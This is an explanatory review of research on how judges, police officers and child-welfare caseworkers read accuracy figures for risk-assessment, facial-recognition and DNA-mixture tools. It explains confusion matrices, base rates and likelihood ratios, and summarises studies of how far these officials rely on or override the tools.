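# How decision-makers interpret performance information about algorithmic tools

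## What does an accuracy figure say about an algorithmic tool, and what does it leave out?

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use software to estimate things that officials cannot observe directly, such as whether a defendant will offend again, whose face a camera recorded, whose DNA a stain contains, or whether a child is in danger at home. The software makes mistakes, so developers and testing bodies publish performance figures, including accuracy rates, error rates and likelihood ratios. Judges, jurors, police officers and caseworkers must decide how much weight to give an output, usually without statistical training. Researchers in psychology, law and human-computer interaction have studied how people read these figures, often using lay volunteers in place of professionals. The common figures mean less than they seem to, so judging whether someone has read one well requires knowing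 what it means.

### The tools and their readers

A risk assessment tool is software or a scoring sheet that estimates the chance of an outcome such as rearrest or missing a court date. Judges in the United States see its output when they decide on pretrial release, sentencing or parole. The best-known examples are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up nine factors about the defendant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on the use of such tools in courts, notes that most of them rest on older statistical methods, despite the talk of artificial intelligence.

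Forensic software produces output that links a person to a crime. In a facial recognition search, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, an interview study with 17 people in the US public defence community, report that many police departments formally treat a possible match as an investigative lead and not as grounds for arrest. The officer then decides whether to pursue the lead. DNA-mixture software, also known as probabilistic genotyping software, handles samples too complex for an analyst to interpret by hand. It produces a likelihood ratio, which prosecutors may present to jurors deciding on guilt.

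In child welfare, the standard example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since August 2016. Call screeners and their supervisors see its risk score when they decide whether a report of abuse or neglect warrants an investigation.

An agency may use accuracy figures to choose a product before any particular case arises. The Home Office chose the supplier of a new British police search algorithm partly on how bidders' algorithms performed in its own test environment, according to its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm. A judge may also have to decide whether a jury should hear evidence from such a tool. US federal rules require expert evidence to come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a new rule that would extend both requirements to AI output offered without an expert,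 but in May 2026 it held the draft back for further study.

### One tool, 1,000 defendants

Suppose that a court applies a risk assessment tool to 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 will reoffend if released. The tool gives the right answer for 70% of those who will reoffend and for 70% of those who will not. (The numbers are invented, though not far from what real tools achieve.) A confusion matrix sorts the results into four cells:

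| | Reoffends | Does not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as high risk | 140 (true positives) | 240 (false positives) | 380 |
| Tool rates as low risk | 60 (false negatives) | 560 (true negatives) | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Here the tool correctly flags 140 people who reoffend and correctly does not flag 560 who don't, so its accuracy is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the tool wrongly flags, here 240 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool misses, here 60 of the 200 people who reoffend, also 30%. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

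A judge deciding about a flagged defendant most needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Here it is 140 out of 380, or 37%. A judge who hears "30% false positive rate" could easily conclude that a flagged defendant has a 70% chance of reoffending, when most flagged defendants will not reoffend. This mistake comes from confusing two denominators, since the 240 defendants wrongly flagged are 30% of everyone who does not reoffend but 63% of everyone the tool flags.

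The flag is still informative, since it raises the estimated chance of reoffending from 20% to 37%. But accuracy is a poor measure of how informative it is. A tool that rated every defendant low risk would be 80% accurate on this group, ten percentage points more than the real tool, yet it would miss all 200 reoffenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a similar example with a rarer outcome: where fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

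The base rate also changes how likely a flag is to be correct, even when accuracy stays at 70%. If half of the 1,000 defendants were going to reoffend, the same tool would make 350 correct flags and 150 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 70%. If only 5% were going to reoffend, it would make 35 correct flags and 285 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 11%.

A likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. It states how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival one. In the example, a flag has a 70% probability if the defendant will reoffend and a 30% probability if not, so the ratio is about 2.3. To get from there to a conclusion one needs the odds before the evidence:

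odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds before are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.33 gives 0.58, which is 140 to 240, or 37% again.

DNA-mixture software reports far larger ratios, but the arithmetic is the same. The program might compare the hypothesis that the defendant and two unknown people contributed to a sample with the hypothesis that three unknown people did. A ratio of one million means that the DNA findings are a million times more probable under the first hypothesis, not that the odds are a million to one that the defendant contributed. If no other evidence distinguished the defendant from ten million other people, the odds after the DNA findings would be about one to ten. If other evidence had already made the odds even, they would become a million to one.

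Jin and Salehi describe how the ratio also depends on the analyst's choices, including the two hypotheses and the assumed number of contributors. The ratio is not an error rate, because it does not measure how often the program produces a high ratio for someone who did not contribute to the sample. Only tests on samples of known origin can measure that. In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, concluded in a draft review that there was too little public data to assess the methods' reliability independently. It published the final version in December 2024.

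### Thresholds and scores

Most tools produce an output that someone has to convert into a yes or a no. A risk model, for example, produces a probability, and someone has to choose the probability at which "high risk" begins. Lowering that threshold catches more reoffenders but also wrongly flags more people who would not reoffend, so a false positive rate describes a tool only at a particular threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as a value judgement because it trades one kind of error against the other.

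Researchers often avoid relying on a single threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all possible thresholds. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. An AUC of 0.70 means that the reoffender would score higher in 70% of such pairs, but it is easy to mistake for 70% accuracy or a 70% chance that a flag is right. A judge deciding on one defendant does not make this paired comparison.

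Calibration is probably the more useful property for interpreting a single score, but very few validation studies report it. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it scores at a 10% risk go on to reoffend, and likewise for other scores.

### Searching a million photographs

Even a very low error rate can produce many errors when software makes many comparisons. A facial recognition algorithm with a false match rate of 0.001% wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, so a search against a million photographs yields about ten false matches. If the software also finds the person sought, about one match in eleven is correct, but if that person is not in the database, all the matches are wrong.

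NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the probability that a search for an absent person returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of photographs. For the algorithm above, that is about 1% with 1,000 photographs and over 99.99% with a million. Test results for the NEC software that two British police forces use are consistent with the formula. Computer Weekly reported false matches for one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. However, NIST cautions that the formula does not apply to a significant minority of search algorithms, some of which keep the false positive rate steady as the database grows.

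Searches of larger databases also produce more convincing mistakes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs of Black men for a different person who most closely resembled the one being searched for, then placed each lookalike in a six-photo lineup. Participants who had studied the original person's face made more wrong identifications, and were more confident in them, when the lookalike came from a larger collection. The participants were not witnesses to real crimes, but a witness who picks out the software's candidate may be repeating the software's error rather than independently confirming its answer.

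The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the search software in Britain's Police National Database, shows how much depends on which figure a reader sees. The laboratory searched about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers. With no threshold, the software put the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. Without a threshold, a search for anyone else returns nothing but wrong faces. Thresholds bring the second kind of error down, at a price:

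| Face-match threshold | Finds the person, if in the database | Returns a wrong person, if the person sought is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |

The base rate here is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.70. If 900 concern people in the database, the software finds nearly all of them, and about 33 of the other 100 searches point to the wrong person. If only 100 do, it finds about 100 people, and about 293 of the other 900 searches point to the wrong person. An investigator trying to identify a suspect generally does not know which situation applies.

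### Why a test figure may not hold in use

Police may use a facial recognition tool at a different match threshold from the one used in testing. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold to reduce bias, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing potential matches from 56% to 14%. The authorities refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results apply.

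The inputs may also differ. The laboratory's test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, shows recent algorithms picking out a 2004 portrait of Grother from among 12 million other people, even when the search photograph was in full profile. But Grother restricts the claim that search succeeds to cases where the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, and the image falls within certain limits of blur, resolution, pose and lighting.

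It is less clear what goes wrong outside those limits. Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between different people, and hence false matches. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) found roughly the reverse, with false positives peaking near the original image quality and missed matches rising as images got worse. The experiment used computer-generated faces, one open-source recognition model and a database of only 167 faces, so its results may not apply to police systems. The disagreement suggests that nobody should simply adjust a laboratory figure up or down for a bad image. A police force would need results for its own software on the kind of image it searches.

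An average can also hide large differences between groups. At the 0.80 threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found a false positive rate of 2.7% overall, but 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A police force whose searches involve a different mix of people will have a different overall rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the existing evidence on risk assessment tools too weak to establish how a given tool would perform outside the setting where it was validated.

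There is a further problem with what counts as a correct answer. Validation studies of risk tools often use rearrest or a new conviction as the outcome, which misses unreported crime and varies with how intensively police work an area. They also observe outcomes only for people whom judges released. If judges detained some defendants for reasons absent from the data, the released ones are a misleading guide to how the rest would have behaved. In child welfare, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives a narrower description: the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a reasonable proxy for harm, but some harmed children stay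 at home, and a tool could predict removals well while missing them. (What should count as an error is sometimes a matter of open dispute between the parties to a case.)

Even a figure without these problems describes a group. The 37% in the worked example is an average over 380 flagged people, some barely over the threshold and some far above it. A judge may also know things about a defendant that the tool never received. The federal evidence rules reflect a version of this gap by separately requiring that a method be reliable and that someone apply it reliably to the case at hand. A good test result is strong evidence that a tool meets the first requirement, but much weaker evidence on the second.

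### Trust, reliance and prior belief

Studies of how people respond to accuracy figures distinguish stated accuracy, the share of correct outputs that people are told a tool achieved in testing, from observed accuracy, the share it gets right while a person is using it. The responses they measure include trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people, and reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the tool's output. A caseworker might distrust a score but follow it because an override needs a supervisor's approval, and a judge might think well of a tool but rarely act on its output.

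Reliance is hard to measure, even in the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review that judges in the first randomised trial of the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time when they received them. Yet these judges' rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. Judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% figure probably overstates reliance. A more direct measure is how often people change their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a 2019 laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described in the same review, participants did so in 7% of cases.

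Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the example, that would mean accepting 700 outputs and rejecting 300, but the accuracy figure does not show which 300 are wrong. Automation bias is following a tool's output despite available signs that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its performance warrants.

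Prior beliefs about a tool and prior beliefs about a case have different effects on how people interpret the tool's output. A juror may believe that DNA software is nearly infallible, or that police technology is generally junk. Either belief should affect the juror's trust in every output in the same way, whichever side it favours. But if a juror already thinks the defendant is guilty, a match can seem convincing and an exclusion can seem like a glitch. Selective adherence means following a tool's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes about the case.

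Some of what looks like selective adherence may be sound reasoning, because people should combine a tool's output with what they already believed about the case. Suppose a judge has good reason, from facts the tool did not consider, to put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 5%. A flag from the example tool should raise that estimate to only about 11%, so the judge can still reasonably release the defendant. The judge would be wrong, however, to treat the flag as weaker evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome. Researchers cannot distinguish this mistake from sound reasoning if their experiment only counts how often people reject outputs they disagree with.

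## How do judges treat algorithmic tools in practice?

Defence lawyers say that judges accept forensic software with little question, but interviews with judges and records of their decisions show that judges often disregard risk scores. Accuracy figures hardly come up in the research on either tool.

### Forensic software, as defence lawyers see it

The evidence that judges are uncritical comes mainly from Jin and Salehi, who interviewed 13 public defenders and four specialists who help them with technical matters. The interviews took place between December 2022 and August 2023, usually lasted about an hour, and covered cases involving facial recognition, DNA-mixture software and similar tools. In some interviews, the researchers also showed storyboards of possible software tests and asked how the participant would present the results in court.

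Several participants said that judges and jurors regard machines as objective and therefore reliable. One summed up the attitude as "A machine did it. A machine doesn't have feelings." Others described judges who admitted DNA-mixture software because they trusted conventional DNA analysis. That inference is weak because scientists still dispute how reliable the software is on complex mixtures, even though they broadly agree that conventional methods work on a large, well-preserved sample from one person.

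Participants also thought that judges deferred to the police and prosecutors who use the software. One said that a judge who needs reappointment takes a political risk by excluding a tool that the police call essential. On statistics, one participant said that jurors hear a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion as certainty. Some feared that an error rate of 0.001% would seem insignificant to a judge or jury, even though it produces false matches in a large database.

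Jin and Salehi draw on these accounts to propose three influences on how people judge a tool's reliability. The first is deliberation, since a jury may hear two sides argue over what counts as an error, such as whether a search that returns the right person among ten candidates has also produced nine false positives. The second is presentation, including how complex a figure is and which other numbers accompany it. The third is people's prior beliefs about the technology and those who use it. Jin and Salehi offer all three as subjects for research and did not test them.

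This evidence comes only from the defence side. Jin and Salehi acknowledge that they interviewed no judges, jurors or prosecutors. Defence lawyers know their courts well, but they remember the motions they lost and have to guess at a judge's reasons. They also described judges who were willing to ask questions. Several participants said that once a judge gave them a real chance to examine the software, the prosecution withdrew the evidence or offered a better plea deal. Such cases end without a ruling on reliability, so the record may show little of judges' scepticism.

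In facial recognition cases, the judge may never have to consider the software. Police treat the match as a lead and put the person's photograph in a lineup, and the prosecution then relies on the witness who picks it out. Admissibility hearings cover only evidence a party plans to use at trial. One participant had asked judges to extend them to investigative leads, and most had refused. These refusals could reflect how judges read procedure more than any belief about how well the software works, though a defence lawyer may reasonably see them as uncritical acceptance.

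### Risk scores, as judges describe them

The best-known evidence of judges ignoring algorithms comes from fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin. Her paper *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares how people use algorithms in newsrooms and criminal courts. The court research covered three courts in the United States and one in France, and included interviews with judges, defence attorneys and probation officers (Stanford News, 2017). Managers liked to call their organisations data-driven, but staff's use of the tools was less straightforward. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) summarises Christin's finding for one Southern courtroom, where judges effectively ignored the scores because they saw them as a form of oversight that devalued their skills.

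Pennsylvania judges made little use of a tool that the state introduced in 2020 to help them find candidates for alternative sentences, and fear of oversight does not explain why. The tool calculates a risk score but does not show it. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form displays the words "Additional Information", a prompt to order a background report on the defendant. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in the state, along with probation officers and sentencing commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The commission's own data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

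Most of the reasons had little to do with accuracy. Judges had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Many did not know where on the form to look. One did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview with Pruss. Judges often raised concerns about bias and about reducing people to numbers, but usually later in the conversation. One judge cited an outside audit that had found the tool less accurate for people it rated high risk than for those it rated low risk, a rare example in these studies of a judge using a performance figure.

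Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. They probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did, so their lack of interest is stronger evidence that other judges are uninterested too. But because the tool doesn't show judges its score, the study is a poor test of how they respond to scores.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who see algorithmic scores in four large urban courts, and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the courts. The judges had a few minutes per case and little information. Many doubted the accuracy of the scores but used them anyway when it suited the case. One judge said a high score was a reason to look for its cause and decide whether to agree with the score, but also that scores were most useful when there was no time to read the file. Another found very high and very low scores helpful and those in the middle nearly useless.

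One judge routinely discounted high scores that came from an old criminal record, and low scores where the charge involved a dangerous weapon. At a hearing Esthappan later observed, a public defender argued for releasing a client with a low score, and the same judge interrupted to order detention because the defendant had allegedly used a high-capacity magazine. The score took no account of weapons, so the judge may have been adding information that the tool lacked. The decision could also have been selective adherence, and observing the hearing is not enough to tell which it was.

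Scores also helped protect judges from public criticism. Judges feared that if they released someone who went on to hurt a person, the story could reach the news. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble carried no similar risk of bad publicity. One judge admitted citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Most hearings Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a "statistically validated" assessment guided the court's decisions. The judges invoked validation as a source of authority but did not say how often the tool was wrong.

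Schwarting and Ulbricht also describe judges playing down a score and keeping it out of their legal reasoning, and they connect this to judges' professional autonomy. But Esthappan reports that the judges in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) valued risk scores, largely because the scores replaced basic uncertainty with a statistical probability.

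### Eight judges think aloud

Interviews depend on what judges remember or choose to say. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tried to study decisions more directly by asking eight sitting state judges, all regular users of the PSA, to think aloud as they chose release conditions for fictional defendants based on real cases. Each judge completed about four cases on average.

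After each decision, the judge saw a counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to the inputs that would have changed the tool's output. For example, it might show that the tool would have recommended lighter conditions if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two. The researchers hoped these explanations would show judges how sensitive a recommendation was to its inputs. A judge might trust a recommendation less if it depended on a single old conviction, or might ask about the circumstances of that conviction.

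The judges mistook the hypothetical changes in the explanations for new facts about the defendant. Some wanted to know what the pending charge was, though there was none. Others could not understand how the same person's record had become both better and worse. Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges kept their original decisions. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four judges could explain the idea back, but they handled the cases much as the first four had.

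Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training led judges to misread the explanations. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but these explanations describe a defendant with a different past in order to reveal something about the tool. One judge understood this purpose, saying that if one factor moved the recommendation by several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math". The evidence is limited to eight judges and one screen design, and a better layout might have worked. Still, the result suggests that extra information about a tool can mislead experienced professionals who use it at work.

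The sessions also showed how judges interpreted the tool's ordinary output. One objected to a score of 2 for new criminal activity because the defendant had only one charge, apparently mistaking a prediction for a description of the current case. Judges who said they mostly ignored the scores also described deferring to them, particularly when the scores were very high or very low. One reported being asked to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool. Judges had been told in training that the decision was theirs, but that an evaluation would be impossible if they never followed the tool. A judge who followed the recommendations for this reason could appear in court records to rely heavily on the tool without trusting it much.

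### How much scores change decisions

A judge's account of how much a score mattered may be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges claim to weigh many factors when setting bail, but in one experiment a rule using two factors best fit about three quarters of participants. Surveys have the same weakness. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually acted in line with a tool they did not usually agree with.

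Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They went against about 12% of recommendations to release, but more than half of recommendations to detain. Even so, they did not ignore the tool. At the point on the risk scale where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. (The score shown to the judge also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the recommendation may not deserve all the credit.)

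It is harder to tell whether the overrides were sensible. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those people, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released many defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the results of those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

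By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

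This result is more useful than the override rate alone because it suggests that most of these judges were wrong to think they could improve on the tool, at least if the aim was to prevent misconduct at a given release rate. In this city, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges must also consider punishment and deterrence, so the same comparison would be less fair to them.

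The study with the strongest design is the randomised trial of the PSA mentioned earlier, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases. The trial randomised whether the judge received the PSA's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, usually with a more lenient decision. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's rate of agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points, so little of the agreement in the other cases came from the tool.

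The researchers also could not observe whether a person who received cash bail would have offended on a signature bond, which made it harder to tell whether the recommendations improved accuracy. But because cases were randomly assigned to include the recommendation or not, the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If seeing the recommendation led the judge to give signature bonds to two more of these people in every 100 cases, then two fewer must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers could therefore estimate the change in errors without knowing the total number.

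There was no significant change overall or within groups by race and gender. When overriding the tool, the judge did not reliably identify which recommendations were wrong. However, always following the tool would have been worse, because it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

This result may be compatible with the finding that an algorithm outperformed most bail judges, because a tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend bail too readily. The two studies examined different tools in different places, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, including the county's rule for turning scores into bail recommendations. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes the effect of a strict or lenient threshold.

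Other evidence suggests limited and uneven influence. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan studied sentencing data and judges' attitudes in Virginia, a supposed national model, and asked why officials so often fail to use risk tools consistently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and it reports no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the recommendations' influence seems to have declined over time. The review's conclusion applies to the average case. A judge could still follow some bad recommendations and reject some good ones, and the Dane County result is compatible with that.

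### Why would judges treat the tools differently?

None of these studies gave the same judges a forensic result and a risk score with comparable accuracy figures, so the evidence on possible explanations is indirect.

Jin and Salehi suggest that forensic software benefits from the reputation of forensic science, whereas risk tools face a general resistance to innovation in criminal justice. This explanation fits reports of judges who extended their trust in conventional DNA analysis to DNA-mixture software. How much such prior beliefs change the weight people give to evidence is a question for experiments. The explanation fits facial recognition less well, because the rules on investigative leads can keep a judge from considering its reliability at all.

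The judges and lawyers Christin studied disliked using tools from a company they knew nothing about, but who developed a tool is probably not the main reason judges disregard it. A public agency spent a decade developing Pennsylvania's tool and held several public hearings, as *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) recounts, but judges ignored it. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants, and judges there still overrode most of its recommendations to detain. Defence lawyers complain that companies selling forensic software use trade secret claims to hide how it works, and say that judges accept the software anyway.

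Deference to prosecutors could in principle explain why judges accept forensic software but override risk scores. Prosecutors usually present forensic software as part of their case, while a risk score may have nobody arguing for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges setting bail seemed to rely almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations, which would leave a score little influence. But deference cannot explain the overrides in the bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges often released people whom the tool would have detained, even though prosecutors almost never attended.

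Accountability probably matters more. A judge who excludes DNA evidence may anger the police and weaken a prosecution, but can instead admit it and let the jury decide what it is worth. In a release decision, the judge gets the blame if something goes wrong. Judges therefore have a reason to admit forensic evidence, and to cite a risk score when it supports what they want to do. Esthappan's interviews are good evidence that judges use risk scores this way. The evidence that they admit forensic evidence for this reason is mostly defence lawyers' opinions about judges' motives.

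The most convincing explanation is that judges have a different task with forensic software than with risk scores. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, argues that research on judges' attitudes to technology neglects the laws and procedures that govern how they can act on a score. The same point applies to forensic software. In an admissibility ruling, a judge decides whether a method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the evidence, and can admit it despite having doubts. A risk score, by contrast, bears on a prediction that the judge has to make anyway, often with facts that the tool never received. Some courts also tell judges to be careful with scores. Wisconsin, for example, requires a written warning about COMPAS.

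Risk tools are wrong often enough that a judge could override them in 18% or 30% of cases without distrusting them. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, a judge with perfect foresight would reject 30% of the tool's outputs, including 63% of its high-risk flags. A judge could therefore admit a DNA result and override a risk score while having the same opinion of both tools. A fairer comparison would look at trials without a jury, where the judge decides how much weight to give a DNA result or a facial match.

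## How do police officers and caseworkers treat matches and scores?

Police officers and caseworkers often act on a tool's output long before a judge sees the case. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County went against many incorrect scores, but police in the United States have arrested at least nine people after false facial recognition matches. Performance figures play almost no part in either kind of work, so the main difference seems to be what other information staff can check.

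### What staff have in front of them

After a facial recognition search, an officer or a specialist examiner compares the original photograph, called the probe, with the software's ranked list of candidates, which can be long. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested, the search covered 49 million photographs, and Argueta and colleagues report that the examiner picked the ninth of 243 candidates. The software's similarity score measures how alike two faces are, but not how often candidates with that score are the wrong person.

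A call screener in Allegheny County hears an allegation of abuse or neglect, can look up the family's records, and sees a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how an early version of the tool calculated this score. Two models estimated each child's chance of removal from home and of another call to the hotline. The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 and displayed the family's highest rank from either model. A score of 18 therefore means that a child in the family ranks high compared with other cases. It isn't a probability of harm, and the tool didn't explain it.

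Some agencies decide in groups. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which a social worker looked up a family's scores and read them aloud before the group decided whether to investigate. The group discussed families in the control group in the same way, but without scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that organisational pressure, lack of time and scarce resources largely determine how such decisions are made, which is a reason for caution about experiments that remove all three.

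### Does a tool change an officer's mind?

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock AI system on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing offender, one of which the system recommended. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location most officers would favour. For example, officers expect people who rob cash machines to escape by fast car, so a location near the highway fitted their professional judgement and the alternative did not.

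Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted police judgement. When it did not, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The effect of explanations was not statistically significant.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their evidence is stronger for trust than for whether officers follow the recommendations. They found that agreement with an officer's own judgment raised trust and, in a separate analysis, that officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it. They did not report a direct test of whether agreement made officers more likely to follow the system. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because an officer who goes where the system recommends may have been going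 there already.

The experiment also can't show that the officers were wrong, because neither location was the correct answer. An officer with experience of robberies has some reason to doubt advice that points away from the highway. Trust in the unwelcome recommendations stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so the officers did not dismiss them outright.

More elaborate explanations don't seem to help much. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system with retired police officers and lay users. The combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

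Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, similarly found through interviews that frontline public officials most often combined a tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was less common, and deferring to it was rare. However, interviews may understate how often officials defer, because few would happily describe themselves as deferring to a machine.

### Do officials follow advice that fits a stereotype?

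The idea of selective adherence comes from experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Dutch participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias. But participants could have given too much weight to both the algorithm and the expert, which this comparison would not detect.

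A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

Neither of those experiments used civil servants. The only one that did, with 1,345 participants, found neither selective adherence nor automation bias. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm a national issue. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed it after the fact. The evidence that people follow algorithms selectively along ethnic lines therefore comes from lay participants.

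### What happened when the child-welfare scores were wrong

After Allegheny County introduced a risk-scoring tool for its call screeners, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the models, often zeros in place of real records, and some families' scores came out too low or too high. The fault made it possible to study how screeners respond to false scores, which nobody could ethically give them as an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

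The staff did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of referrals, probably as many as the agency could handle, but their choices matched the scores more closely. Among cases that belonged in the highest risk band, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet staff resisted many of the scoring errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases where it was too low and about 30% of the others. For families whose correct score was in the highest band, the chance of an investigation hardly depended on the displayed score.

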